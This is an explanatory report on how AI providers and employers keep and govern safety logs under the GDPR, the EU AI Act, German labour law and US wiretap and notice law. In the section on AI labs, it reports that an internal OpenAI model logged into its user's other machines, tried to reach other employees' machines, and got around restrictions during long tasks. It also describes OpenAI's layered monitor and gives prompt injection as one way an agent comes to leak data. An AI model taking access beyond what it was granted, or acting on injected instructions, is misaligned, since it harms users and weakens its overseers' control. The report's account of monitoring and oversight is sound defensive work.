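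Providers can reasonably argue that they remain processors. The GDPR obliges processors to keep data secure, and detecting a stolen API key protects the customer. A customer that accepts standard terms describing the monitoring has arguably instructed the provider to carry it out. The argument is weaker when the provider studies jailbreaks for the benefit of its other users, compares several customers' traffic, or investigates the customer itself, since a company is unlikely to instruct its supplier to gather evidence against it. Compulsory retention also weakens the argument, because a customer that cannot shorten the period or switch off the analysis has little control over the processing.

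One provider can therefore have both roles for the same prompt: processor when it generates the answer and controller when it searches the log for misuse. This would change several things in the contract:

- The provider needs its own lawful basis for monitoring, and its own Article 9 exception if the log contains health data. It can't borrow the insurer's.
- The insurer is now disclosing data to another controller. It needs a lawful basis for the disclosure and must generally tell people who receives their data.
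- A standard processing agreement obliges the processor to delete or return the data when the service ends. The parties need separate terms for whatever the provider keeps as a controller, including the period, the permitted uses and the people who may read it.
- People can send requests for access or erasure directly to the provider, so the contract should settle who answers them.
- If the data leave the EU, the parties may need a different version of the EU's standard transfer clauses.

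A contract can lawfully have the provider monitor either as a processor following the customer's instructions or openly as a separate controller. The worst arrangement is a contract that calls the provider a processor throughout while the provider decides for itself what to search for, because in a dispute a regulator will look at what the provider does rather than what the contract calls it.

Customer-held storage also leaves open whether Anthropic is a controller or a processor. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. Under EFS, Anthropic would still decide what its software looks for in the insurer's log, so it could be partly responsible for the analysis. However, it has a better case for being only a processor than under the June rule, because it has given up the other uses of the content.

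### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit scoring. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. This may not be the company that runs the underlying model, so "system provider" is a clearer term.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Only certain biometric systems have a list of compulsory fields, including the start and end of each use. For other systems, the company has to work out which events serve those purposes.

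Article 19 requires system providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, "in particular" data-protection law, may provide otherwise, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum and exception for deployers. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law requires.

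These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the three logging articles. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

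A company that runs a general-purpose model can't rely on the six-month rule to justify its own misuse log, because the rule applies to the high-risk system, and a company like Anthropic or OpenAI usually supplies only one component of it. Article 25(4), which the European Union also revised, requires the supplier and the system provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendments also let authorities fine companies that fail to do this.

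### How the two laws fit together

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, confirms that data-protection law, including the GDPR, applies to personal data used in connection with the Act's duties, apart from two provisions, one of them the new rule on bias. The most natural reading is that the Act sets a minimum period for keeping the log, while the GDPR limits what goes into it and who can read it. The GDPR could in principle shorten the six-month minimum, but it sets no period of its own, so a company that deleted everything after thirty days and cited the GDPR's storage-limitation principle would be taking a risk.

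The Act also changes the legal basis for keeping records, because a bank that must keep an event record can rely on a legal obligation rather than on legitimate interests. The person concerned then has no right to object, and the bank can refuse erasure for as long as the obligation lasts. If the bank keeps the same record for two years to look for misuse by its staff, the time beyond the required period needs a separate justification.

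Researchers disagree with companies about how much the Act requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI make decisions together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised, which these logs may not reveal. This is an academic argument, not a ruling, but it is useful for privacy because a record that a loan officer opened the assessment, changed it and gave a reason takes little space and need not contain the applicant's documents.

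Official guidance is late. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* records that the board was working on joint guidelines with the European Commission's AI Office. In January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS (the data-protection regulator for the EU's own institutions) promised them for later that year. In June, *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reported that a draft could come soon and that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. It did not list log retention. No draft appeared to be public in early December. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act and the GDPR as overlapping and in some cases inconsistent, and notes that a second reform package, which may change the GDPR itself, is still going through the legislature.

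### The American contrast

American privacy law varies more by sector and state. California requires businesses to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and to disclose how long they keep each category of data or how they determine that period. But its regulations let a service provider use a client's data to investigate security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, even if the contract does not mention that purpose. There is therefore much less dispute in California about whether monitoring for misuse changes the provider's role.

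Some American rules require companies to keep records for longer than the AI Act does. A lender, for example, generally has to keep a consumer's application and the information used to assess it for 25 months after telling the applicant the result.

### A bank with zero data retention

Suppose a European bank builds a system that reads loan applicants' payslips and bank statements and uses a large language model to help score their creditworthiness. The bank has a ZDR agreement with the AI provider. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, lists credit scoring among the Annex III uses, so the logging duties apply from December 2, 2027. Because the bank built the system for its own use, it is both system provider and deployer. If it had bought the system from a software company, that company would be the system provider and the bank would have only the deployer's duties.

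The AI provider keeps its promise of zero data retention (ZDR) to the bank by deleting each application and assessment. The bank has a separate duty to keep records of events in its own scoring system, which only the bank can create. ZDR makes the bank's log more important, because the provider will have nothing to hand over if a supervisor asks five months later why an applicant was refused.

The bank might argue that it never controlled any logs, since the Act covers only those "under their control". This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the bank's system sends every prompt and receives every answer, so the bank can record both. As system provider, the bank must also build a system that can record events.

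The written agreement under Article 25(4) should cover the few facts that only the AI provider has. The most important is which model answered, since Fable 5 can pass a blocked request to an older model. That should rarely happen with payslips, but if it did, two applicants with identical finances could receive assessments from different models. The bank should record the model's name and version with every answer and require notice before the provider replaces the model.

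If the bank starts using the system before December 2027, the AI Act's logging duties will not apply until the bank significantly changes the system's design. The amendments do not specify whether moving to a new language model counts as such a change. Providers retire models often enough that the bank will probably face the question within a year or two. It needs records before then anyway, because the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a person turned down after an automated credit assessment has a right under the GDPR to an explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result.

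The bank also has to assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, explains. The July amendments let the bank refer to its GDPR impact assessment instead of repeating it. It can therefore justify its retention periods in one document, which both its privacy officer and the people responsible for the AI system should approve.

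### Pseudonyms and redaction

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises customers to store an identifier with each request so they can find problematic requests later. Sending user identifiers to Anthropic is optional, and Anthropic asks customers to hash any they send. Nobody can reverse a hash directly, but an ordinary one protects short identifiers poorly. A six-digit staff number has only a million possible values, so an attacker can hash all of them in about a second and look for a match. Customers should use a keyed hash, which combines the number with a secret that only they hold.

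Pseudonymised records are still personal data for the bank, because it can reverse the process. The AI provider may be in a different position, because the Court of Justice held in 2025 that such data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the person. But this helps only with the identifier. In a letter about sharing Google's search data with competitors, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), wrote that hiding who made a search leaves the GDPR fully applicable to other people named in it. The board warned that its comments were specific to that case, but the same reasoning applies to prompts, since hashing the loan officer's number does not protect the data of an applicant whose payslip is attached.

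Redaction tools such as Microsoft's open-source Presidio search text for names, card numbers and similar details and remove them or replace them with labels, but they miss some. If a tool finds 95% of names and misses the rest at random, its chance of finding every name in a document with twenty names is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it finds 99%, the chance is about 82%. A redacted log is safer than the original, but it may still contain personal details, so the bank should still restrict access to it.

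It is better to remove sensitive data before sending the request. A German payslip shows whether the employee pays church tax, which can reveal their religion. If the bank's software extracts and sends only the salary, that detail reaches neither the provider nor the log.

### A retention schedule

The bank can store events, full content and flagged cases as separate records, each with its own retention period. The periods below are illustrative, except for the six-month minimum.

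| Record | What it contains | Period | What detection loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event record | Time, request number, model version, pseudonyms, tool calls, risk score, the loan officer's decision | At least six months, longer if financial-services law requires it | No wording, so investigators can see that something odd happened but often not what |
| Full content | Prompts, attached documents and answers | 30 days | Afterwards, investigators can no longer identify everyone whose data an intruder saw |
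| Redacted content | The same text with names, account numbers and sensitive details replaced by labels | From day 30 to six months | A new detector can search for suspicious wording but not for the removed details |
| Flagged cases | Full text of the flagged session and related ones | Until the case closes, plus 90 days; review after two years | Sessions that nobody connected to the case before day 30 survive only in redacted form |

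The event record is small, but it can still help the bank detect misuse if the pseudonyms stay the same. Using the figures from the earlier calculation, four weekly requests in a thirty-day log give a probability of misuse of only about 0.005%. Six months of scores cover 26 requests and raise the probability to about 27%, without any stored text. If the bank changed the secret key behind the pseudonyms every month to protect its staff, it could not link requests across months, and the probability would fall back to about 0.005%. The bank could instead keep one key for six months and withhold it from the people who read the log, although employee-monitoring law may limit how it uses the scores.

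Deleting the full text hinders investigation more than detection. A detector can score the complete prompt on the first day, before redaction, and store the result. But if the bank discovers in March that a thief used its key in January, the redacted log will show that someone extracted a list of applicants, but not who was on it. The bank may be able to reconstruct the list from its loan files, because the event records show which applications the thief's session opened.

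Keeping full content for only thirty days carries a legal risk. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies to logs that the system generates automatically, so it may also cover complete prompts if the bank's system automatically writes them to its log. The bank should decide at the design stage which events make up the compulsory log, and keep the full text in a separate store with its own written purpose. Any information the bank relied on to grant or refuse the loan belongs in the applicant's credit file for as long as lending rules require. A more cautious bank could keep the full text for six months under strict access controls, but a breach could then expose six times as many payslips.

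Flagged cases also need an end date, or the bank will keep records of its suspicions indefinitely. Someone should approve each extension and record the reason, except for litigation holds. When the bank clears an employee, it can delete the text and keep a short note of the outcome, so that the same false alarm does not start a new investigation.

The retention schedule binds only the bank. Under its zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement, the AI provider may still keep classifier scores and the text of sessions it flagged, for periods the bank did not choose. The bank should list those copies in its impact assessment and find out whether the provider holds them as a processor or a controller, because applicants who want their data erased will need to know which company to ask.

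## Monitoring an AI agent that works alongside employees

The bank's event records contain information about its loan officers as well as its loans. Six months of records would show when each officer works, how often they overrule the model and how quickly they decide. In some countries, including Germany, employment law applies based on what an employer could learn from a system, even if the bank wants the records only to comply with the AI Act and detect theft. Staff representatives in those countries can insist on negotiating before the bank switches the system on.

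### What an agent's log contains about people

Suppose the insurer gives its claims handler an agent that can use her mailbox, her calendar and the company chat. She asks it to get a settlement approved by Friday. The agent reads the messages about the claim, finds that the usual approver is off sick, and sends the draft to his deputy. A log detailed enough for agent monitoring would then contain:

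- the handler's instruction, with its exact wording and time
- the messages the agent opened, some from colleagues who have never used an agent
- the approver's absence, which is information about his health
- the deputy's answer and how long she took to give it
- the agent's written reasoning, perhaps including a guess that the deputy approves small claims without reading them

The guess is the deputy's personal data even if it is wrong. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning probably applies to a model's comments on a colleague. The deputy could therefore ask the insurer for a copy. Companies that store their agents' reasoning should expect such requests.

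The longer an agent works, the more its log records. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user has connected. The log of an agent that watches a mailbox continuously covers far more than the few minutes recorded for a single request, and comes close to a diary of the user and everyone who writes to her.

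### Separating the agent from its user

A company might want to monitor an AI agent without monitoring the employees who work with it. The two kinds of monitoring have different aims but use much of the same information.

| Who is monitored | What the company wants to know | What it needs from the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Did it do something nobody had authorised? | The instruction, the actions and the permissions that covered them |
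| The user | Did an employee use it to cause harm? | The employee's identity and their instructions over time |
| Third parties | Usually nothing, unless one of them tried to manipulate the agent | The messages and files that influenced the agent |

Suppose the agent e-mails a list of claimants to an outside address. The handler may have told it to, an attacker may have hidden an instruction in a message the agent read (prompt injection), or the agent may have misunderstood a harmless request. An investigator has to read the handler's instruction and the incoming messages to find out which, so the company cannot decide in advance to record only the agent's mistakes.

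OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an incident during a test of new safeguards. An internal model detected that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging into its user's other machines. It also tried unsuccessfully to access machines belonging to other OpenAI employees. OpenAI could recognise this as a failure only because its records linked the machines to their owners.

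Companies can limit what the log is used for more easily than they can separate its contents. A security team can search for actions outside an agent's permissions without searching by employee, and personnel managers do not need access. Pseudonyms hide employees' identities from the AI provider better than from the employer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and Anthropic's advice both recommend hashing user identifiers, but the employer can still match the hashes to its staff list.

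The best protection for third parties is to log a reference to each message instead of copying its text. The message then stays in the mail system under its existing access rules, and investigators have to open it there. If somebody deletes the message first, the evidence is lost. A hash stored in the log could prove that a recovered copy is genuine, but it could not restore the text.

### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

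The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. In July 2007, a Romanian company recorded about a week of an engineer's messages on a chat account that he had opened at its request to answer customers. The transcript ran to 45 pages and included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother. The company dismissed him for breaking its ban on private use. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. He knew about the ban, but the company had not warned him that it might read his messages.

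The judgment gives national courts a list of questions to ask about workplace monitoring. Applied to an agent's log, they are quite demanding:

1. Did the employer give clear notice beforehand? "We log AI use for security" would probably be too vague if software also reads every message the agent opens. The notice should go to all staff, since the agent may read messages from people who do not use it.
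2. How intrusive is the monitoring? Recording that an agent sent a message is less intrusive than recording the text. It also matters how long the monitoring lasts and how many people can see the results.
3. What is the reason? Reading content needs a weightier justification than recording traffic. A known attack on the company's agents is a better reason than general caution.
4. Would a less intrusive method work? An employer that lets an agent into every mailbox and then logs everything it reads could have given the agent less access.
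5. What happens to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for the stated purpose?
6. What safeguards are there? In particular, the employer should not be able to see the content of communications unless it has warned the employee of that possibility.

In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court applied similar reasoning to a keylogger, which resembles an agent log more closely. The employer of a dismissed programmer had used it to record everything he typed and take regular screenshots. The employer had announced that it would log internet traffic, but it had no concrete suspicion against him. The court refused to consider the recordings. A full log of prompts and agent actions can be just as detailed. An employer can defend such a log better if software scans it for specific dangers and people read it only when they have a reason. The court would not have accepted the chance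 that the log might be useful later as a justification for keeping it.

These rules still apply to a log that leaves out content. In April 2025, Italy's data-protection authority fined the Lombardy Region €50,000, partly because it had kept 90 days of data about employees' e-mails, such as senders and times, without first reaching the union agreement that Italian law requires. The region had also kept records of staff internet use for twelve months. The authority's guidance suggests keeping most such e-mail data for no more than 21 days unless the employer can justify a longer period or has an agreement. An Italian company whose agents handle e-mail might therefore need a union agreement to keep a 30-day log that an American provider considers short.

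### The Hamburg ruling

German law requires more than notice and proportionality. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council, which employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed to" as "able to", so the employer's intent does not matter. If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement risks a court order to stop.

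In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court became the first German court to apply these rules to ChatGPT. The employer, a global maker of medical technology, let staff use AI tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council sought an injunction against the guidelines and the use of the tools.

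The court rejected the application. The law firm Bird & Bird links its view of the surveillance risk to the fact that employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. The court accepted that ChatGPT's maker probably recorded data, but the employer had no access to those records and so could not use them to put pressure on staff. The browser could record use, but a works agreement already covered it. Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) stresses that the employer had provided no AI infrastructure.

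This reasoning makes the ruling a poor precedent for companies that want safety logs. An employer that replaces private accounts with a company account and records who uses it gains the access that the Hamburg employer lacked. The right to co-determination also depends on where the log is kept.

| Arrangement | What the employer can see | Works council's say under no. 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts in a browser | Almost nothing | None, according to the Hamburg court |
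| Company account, with the log held only by the provider | Little directly, but it may be able to request flagged conversations | Arguable |
| Company account with logs for administrators | Who used the model, and often what they wrote | Almost certainly yes |
| Safety log in the employer's own cloud, with alerts to its security team | The same, together with possible misuse | Almost certainly yes |

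Anthropic's EFS offers the last arrangement, which would give a German bank a searchable record of its own employees. Under Anthropic's original rule, the bank's managers had no such record to search. A works council might well prefer that rule, although customers' lawyers preferred the newer design.

A company may still be subject to co-determination if it leaves the log with the provider. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court ruled on a case in which employees had to pass a fingerprint scanner at a customer's premises. The court held that the employer had to negotiate with its works council, even though the customer ran the scanner, and arrange its contract with the customer accordingly. An employer that requires staff to use a monitored agent is in a similar position. The Hamburg case was different because employees could decline to use ChatGPT.

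An employer has little room to negotiate with a works council over monitoring, because an ordinary customer cannot change how a provider monitors its models. The council may ask for a seven-day log or for one type of alert to be removed, but the employer can agree only to rules for its own conduct: who receives alerts, what they may open and what consequences may follow. If that does not satisfy the council, the company may have to do without the model.

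The Hamburg decision also has limited authority because it came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings. In 2022 the Federal Labour Court treated Microsoft's office suite, which lets administrators monitor its use across a company, as subject to co-determination. A company's own AI agent is much closer to that software than to a private ChatGPT account.

German works councils also have a right to outside help with AI. The law presumes they need an expert when they have to assess an AI system, but they must still agree with the employer on whom to appoint, the cost and the scope of the work. The government's draft estimated a cost of €833 per assignment, which would hardly pay for a thorough study of one agent's permissions and logs.

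### The AI Act's duty to inform workers

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This is weaker than co-determination because the employer does not need their consent. The duty, like the Act's logging duties for these uses, applies only from December 2, 2027.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. An agent that drafts letters is not high-risk merely because it keeps a log. The category probably covers software that scores employees as possible insider threats, but probably not software that scans the log for agents exceeding their permissions. Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they only do a narrow preparatory task, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles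 people.

A company that uses the same monitoring software for a new purpose can therefore take on new legal duties. If the insurer extends its prompt injection detector to rank employees by risk, it should notify staff again and reconsider whether the system is high-risk. The previous year's notice, which described protection against outside attackers, would not cover the ranking.

### American wiretap and notice laws

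American employers have much more freedom. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic communications unless one party consents, and employers usually get that consent through a policy that staff sign. Another federal law generally allows a company to read messages stored on its own systems. So a company is unlikely to break federal law by copying its employees' prompts to a safety log if it has told them.

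Some states require this notice by law. New York employers who monitor e-mail or internet use must inform new employees in writing and obtain an acknowledgment. The penalty is $500 for a first offence and rises to $3,000 for the third and later ones. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. New York exempts processes that only manage the volume or type of traffic to protect a computer system, as long as they do not target an individual. This exemption covers a spam filter, but probably not an agent log that tracks each employee under a stable identifier.

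Outsiders pose a greater legal risk than employees. California requires every party's consent before someone records a confidential conversation, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation. In February 2025, a federal judge there allowed a lawsuit against Google to proceed. Google's AI software had allegedly listened to and transcribed the plaintiffs' calls to the customer-service lines of companies such as Verizon. The judge found it enough at that stage that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. A provider that keeps agent logs can reduce this risk by agreeing in its contracts not to use them for anything else, but an insurer should still tell claimants who call that an AI system is listening.

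### How AI labs monitor their own work

AI developers have unusually strong reasons to monitor the AI agents their employees use, because an agent inside a lab may be able to access the code that trains its successor. They also have reason to worry about the employees themselves, any one of whom could steal or sabotage a valuable model.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes a goal of "eyes on everything" for the company's internal AI development by January 1, 2027. The company wants central records of all its critical development work and plans to have AI search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Its reasons include preventing model theft and making sure nobody, including an AI model, has tampered with training.

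Anthropic's public roadmap does not cover the privacy of the people in those records. It gives no retention period and does not specify who may see an alert about an employee or how the employee could challenge it. Anthropic has removed some details for security reasons but shares the full version with all its full-time employees, so they may know more about this than outsiders. Restricting the records to "critical" development work could exclude much ordinary office activity, depending on how broadly the company interprets "critical".

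After an internal model got around restrictions during long tasks, OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of an agent's actions. OpenAI says the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

By October the system had several layers, described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first uses activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals rather than its words. A second model reviews suspicious activity, further automated stages investigate it, and people respond to what remains. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as its staff's use of agents. Earlier in 2026, Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring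 Systems* had found gaps in what the company monitored.

OpenAI's July account does not discuss staff privacy either, but telling the user first does protect employees. The person who gave the instruction can often explain it in a minute, so a false alarm need not reach their manager. However, this works poorly for catching a dishonest employee, because the alert would give them a chance to hide evidence. A lab that wants to catch both misbehaving agents and dishonest people needs separate procedures, even if the evidence comes from the same log.

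False alerts are as much of a problem in the search for human insiders as in misuse monitoring. If a lab's software checked 5,000 employees every week and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each time, it would produce about 260 false alerts a year, while perhaps catching one real thief. The lab could justify a discreet first check of each alert, but it could hardly justify reading 260 people's messages.

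An agent's log could also reveal who wrote an anonymous safety report. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give staff responsible for serious safety risks a way to report concerns anonymously. If a researcher uses an agent to collect documents for such a report, the log may contain enough to identify them. Labs could exclude the reporting channel from the monitoring and forbid searches intended to identify its users. Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor OpenAI's July account mentions such a rule.

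California also regulates this sort of analysis more directly, through privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026. Businesses must assess the risks before they systematically observe employees and use software to infer, for example, their reliability or behaviour. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, would probably need to do this assessment for its insider monitoring. The regulations do not give employees a right to veto the monitoring.

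### From safety logs to management reports

Employees often fear that logs collected for security will be used in their appraisals. Anthropic's smart reports feature, introduced on October 28, 2026, made this fear more concrete. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) presents the reports as a way for companies to see what work is happening with Claude and where.

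According to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Mashable article, an administrator chooses a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude analyses a sample of the team's sessions. Claude's report groups the work by type, estimates its cost and counts sessions that produced nothing useful or were unrelated to work. It gives only totals for private conversations, but may list other sessions with a short description, the date and the product used.

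Anthropic's feature is off until the customer turns it on, hides names unless the customer separately allows them, and records when somebody views a name. InternetUA adds that Anthropic warns customers not to use the reports for individual appraisal or personnel decisions. These are sensible protections, but in a team of four, a date and a task description will often be enough to identify the person.

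Austria's trade-union federation, ÖGB (2026), argued that the danger of surveillance remains even if the vendor says the tool is not meant for it. In Austrian companies with a works council, monitoring that affects human dignity requires a works agreement, and the federation's examples include tools that record how well people work. The federation wants employers to involve works councils before they buy such software. A German court would probably also give little weight to the vendor's stated intentions, because section 87 depends on what the software can do.

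Smart reports are a management tool rather than a safety control, but both can draw on the same conversations. If a company promises staff that it stores their prompts only for security and then switches on the reports, it breaks that promise and makes the next safety log harder to negotiate.

### What employers and staff have agreed

Works agreements are the usual way to settle these conflicts in Germany and Austria. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, has about 2,500 employees of its own, so it had to negotiate one as an employer. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, the union first let staff try out AI within a protected framework, then drew on that experience to write binding agreements. These are meant to encourage AI in some kinds of work and rule it out in others. A trial also lets both sides see what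 a log contains before they negotiate about it.

Agreements on monitoring software commonly combine a few restrictions that also suit agent logs. The most important is a ban on using the log for appraisal. This barely weakens misuse detection, because a security team does not need to know who works slowly. However, the ban may not keep the log out of court. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court allowed an employer to rely on video from a factory gate in a dismissal case, although a works agreement had ruled out using the footage that way. The court held that employers and works councils cannot decide by agreement what evidence a judge may consider. An agreement should therefore say openly that the log may be used in cases of serious misconduct, and define those cases.

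Role-limited access is easier to enforce because software can do it. Microsoft's insider-risk tools hide usernames by default and let a company give different staff the rights to see alerts, open content and change settings. If an agent's log worked the same way, a security analyst could see that "user 417" triggered an alert, but only a second person could reveal the name. Some German agreements also require a works council member to be present when the name is revealed. This protects staff well but could delay the response to a key stolen at night, so the agreement should let the analyst suspend an account without learning whose it is.

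Reading content only after an alert follows the same logic as Microsoft's rules for its own reviewers of flagged prompts. This protects employees more when alerts are rare. If a detector flags one session in ten, staff have to assume that somebody may read anything they write. A company can address this by telling the works council every quarter how many alerts there were, how many led someone to open content and how many turned out to be justified. The security team could also use those figures to decide whether to keep the detector.

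A works agreement cannot legalise monitoring that data-protection law forbids. The Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024 that works agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements and that courts may review them fully. In that case, a German company had copied employee data to its American parent to test personnel software, including salary details and home addresses that its works agreement did not allow it to transfer. In May 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who sued, because he had lost control of his data. The sum is small, but thousands of employees could have the same claim over an agent log.

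Smaller works councils may struggle to negotiate such terms for every new agent. Klengel argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils try to reduce the risks for their own workforce, but that Germany needs standards that apply beyond a single company in the medium term. Employers and unions do not yet agree on what those standards should be. In December 2026, their national federations reached a common position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

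## Where safety controls and information security conflict

Safety logs contain information that works councils don't want managers to see and security teams don't want thieves to steal. Two other conflicts with security arise because safeguards meant to stop hackers also block some of the people who defend a company's systems, and because outside safety evaluators ask for the broad access that security rules exist to prevent.

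### The safety log as a target

A company normally keeps its source code, passwords and customer files in separate systems, each with its own access rules. A safety log combines parts of all three. A developer who wants an agent to repair a login page may paste in a configuration file that contains the database password. The agent then reads the code and describes the flaw it finds. Anyone who steals the log gets the password, the code and an explanation of how to break in.

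Attackers already search this kind of material for credentials. In August 2025, they stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, and used them to copy customer-service records. These included support tickets, which resemble prompts in that people paste in whatever might help. Google's researchers estimated that the theft may have reached more than 700 organisations, and found that the attackers had searched the records for passwords and cloud access keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data.

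Companies have also exposed AI conversations themselves:

- In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said it might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.
- In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.
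- In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Users had pressed a share button, apparently without realising that the page would be public.
- In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app built on several companies' models. The app's maker had misconfigured its database.

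None of these four was a leading provider's misuse-monitoring log, and all resulted from ordinary mistakes. Each extra copy of data is another chance to misconfigure something, which is a reason to keep fewer copies. Zero data retention (ZDR) at every provider behind Chat & Ask AI would not have made its users any safer, because the app kept its own history.

The argument for keeping a log anyway is that it can reveal a break-in that would otherwise continue. Few companies have the figures to weigh one risk against the other, but hypothetical figures help explain why they disagree. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of a log breach at 1% a year and the cost at $20 million, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Suppose also that once in twenty years the log reveals a stolen key that nobody would otherwise have noticed, saving the insurer $2 million, or an average of $100,000 a year. The expected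 loss is then twice the expected saving, so the insurer should not keep the log.

But the thief would probably have used the key against other companies too. If those attacks would have cost them $3 million, the log's total benefit is $250,000 a year, more than its expected cost. The insurer bears all the risk but gets less than half the benefit. Providers see the attacks on everyone, so it is not surprising that they press for logging while individual customers resist it.

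The insurer can change the result by making the log less useful to a thief. Many access keys have a recognisable format, so software can replace them with hashes before storing the text. Hashing protects access keys better than it protects staff numbers, because a long random key is practically impossible to guess. If a key later appears in an attack, investigators can hash it and find every session that contained it. If measures like this brought the cost of a breach below $10 million, the benefit to the insurer alone would justify keeping the log.

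The log's location also affects the risk of a leak. If the insurer's systems and the provider's each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, keeping a copy in both raises the chance of at least one leak to almost 2%. A provider's store is also a more attractive target because it holds many companies' secrets, although a large provider can afford better defences than a small law firm. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing mostly give the customer control, by leaving the log in the customer's cloud or encrypted with the customer's keys.

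Anthropic also wants fewer people to handle the data in the log. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of having a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some Anthropic products. The system would still need broad access to the log, so its credentials would need especially good protection.

### Safeguards that also block defenders

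To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, defenders often have to write code that exploits it, as attackers do. Anthropic's classifiers therefore block much legitimate security work by default. The company distinguishes this "dual use" work from activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, which it does not unlock for anyone.

Good figures on wrongly blocked work are scarce. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users, but it does not say how often. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers every sensitive subject and includes justified blocks. Security specialists are presumably blocked far more often than the average user.

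Even a low error rate can make an agent unreliable. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of a tester's requests at random, an agent that needs fifty requests has a 36% chance of finishing without an interruption. At 0.5%, the chance is 78%. A hospital's security team may be approved to use only one model, while criminals can switch to a less restricted one. But a provider that removed the blocks for everyone who claimed to be a defender would also remove them for attackers who made that claim.

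A security tester's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's, so reading more prompts is not enough to tell the two apart. Anthropic and OpenAI instead check who the user is, then relax the safeguards for users who pass.

### What verified access demands

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, each with its own requirements. An applicant who does not qualify for a higher level may still get a lower one. The penetration tests in the table below are break-ins that the system's owner has authorised.

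| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
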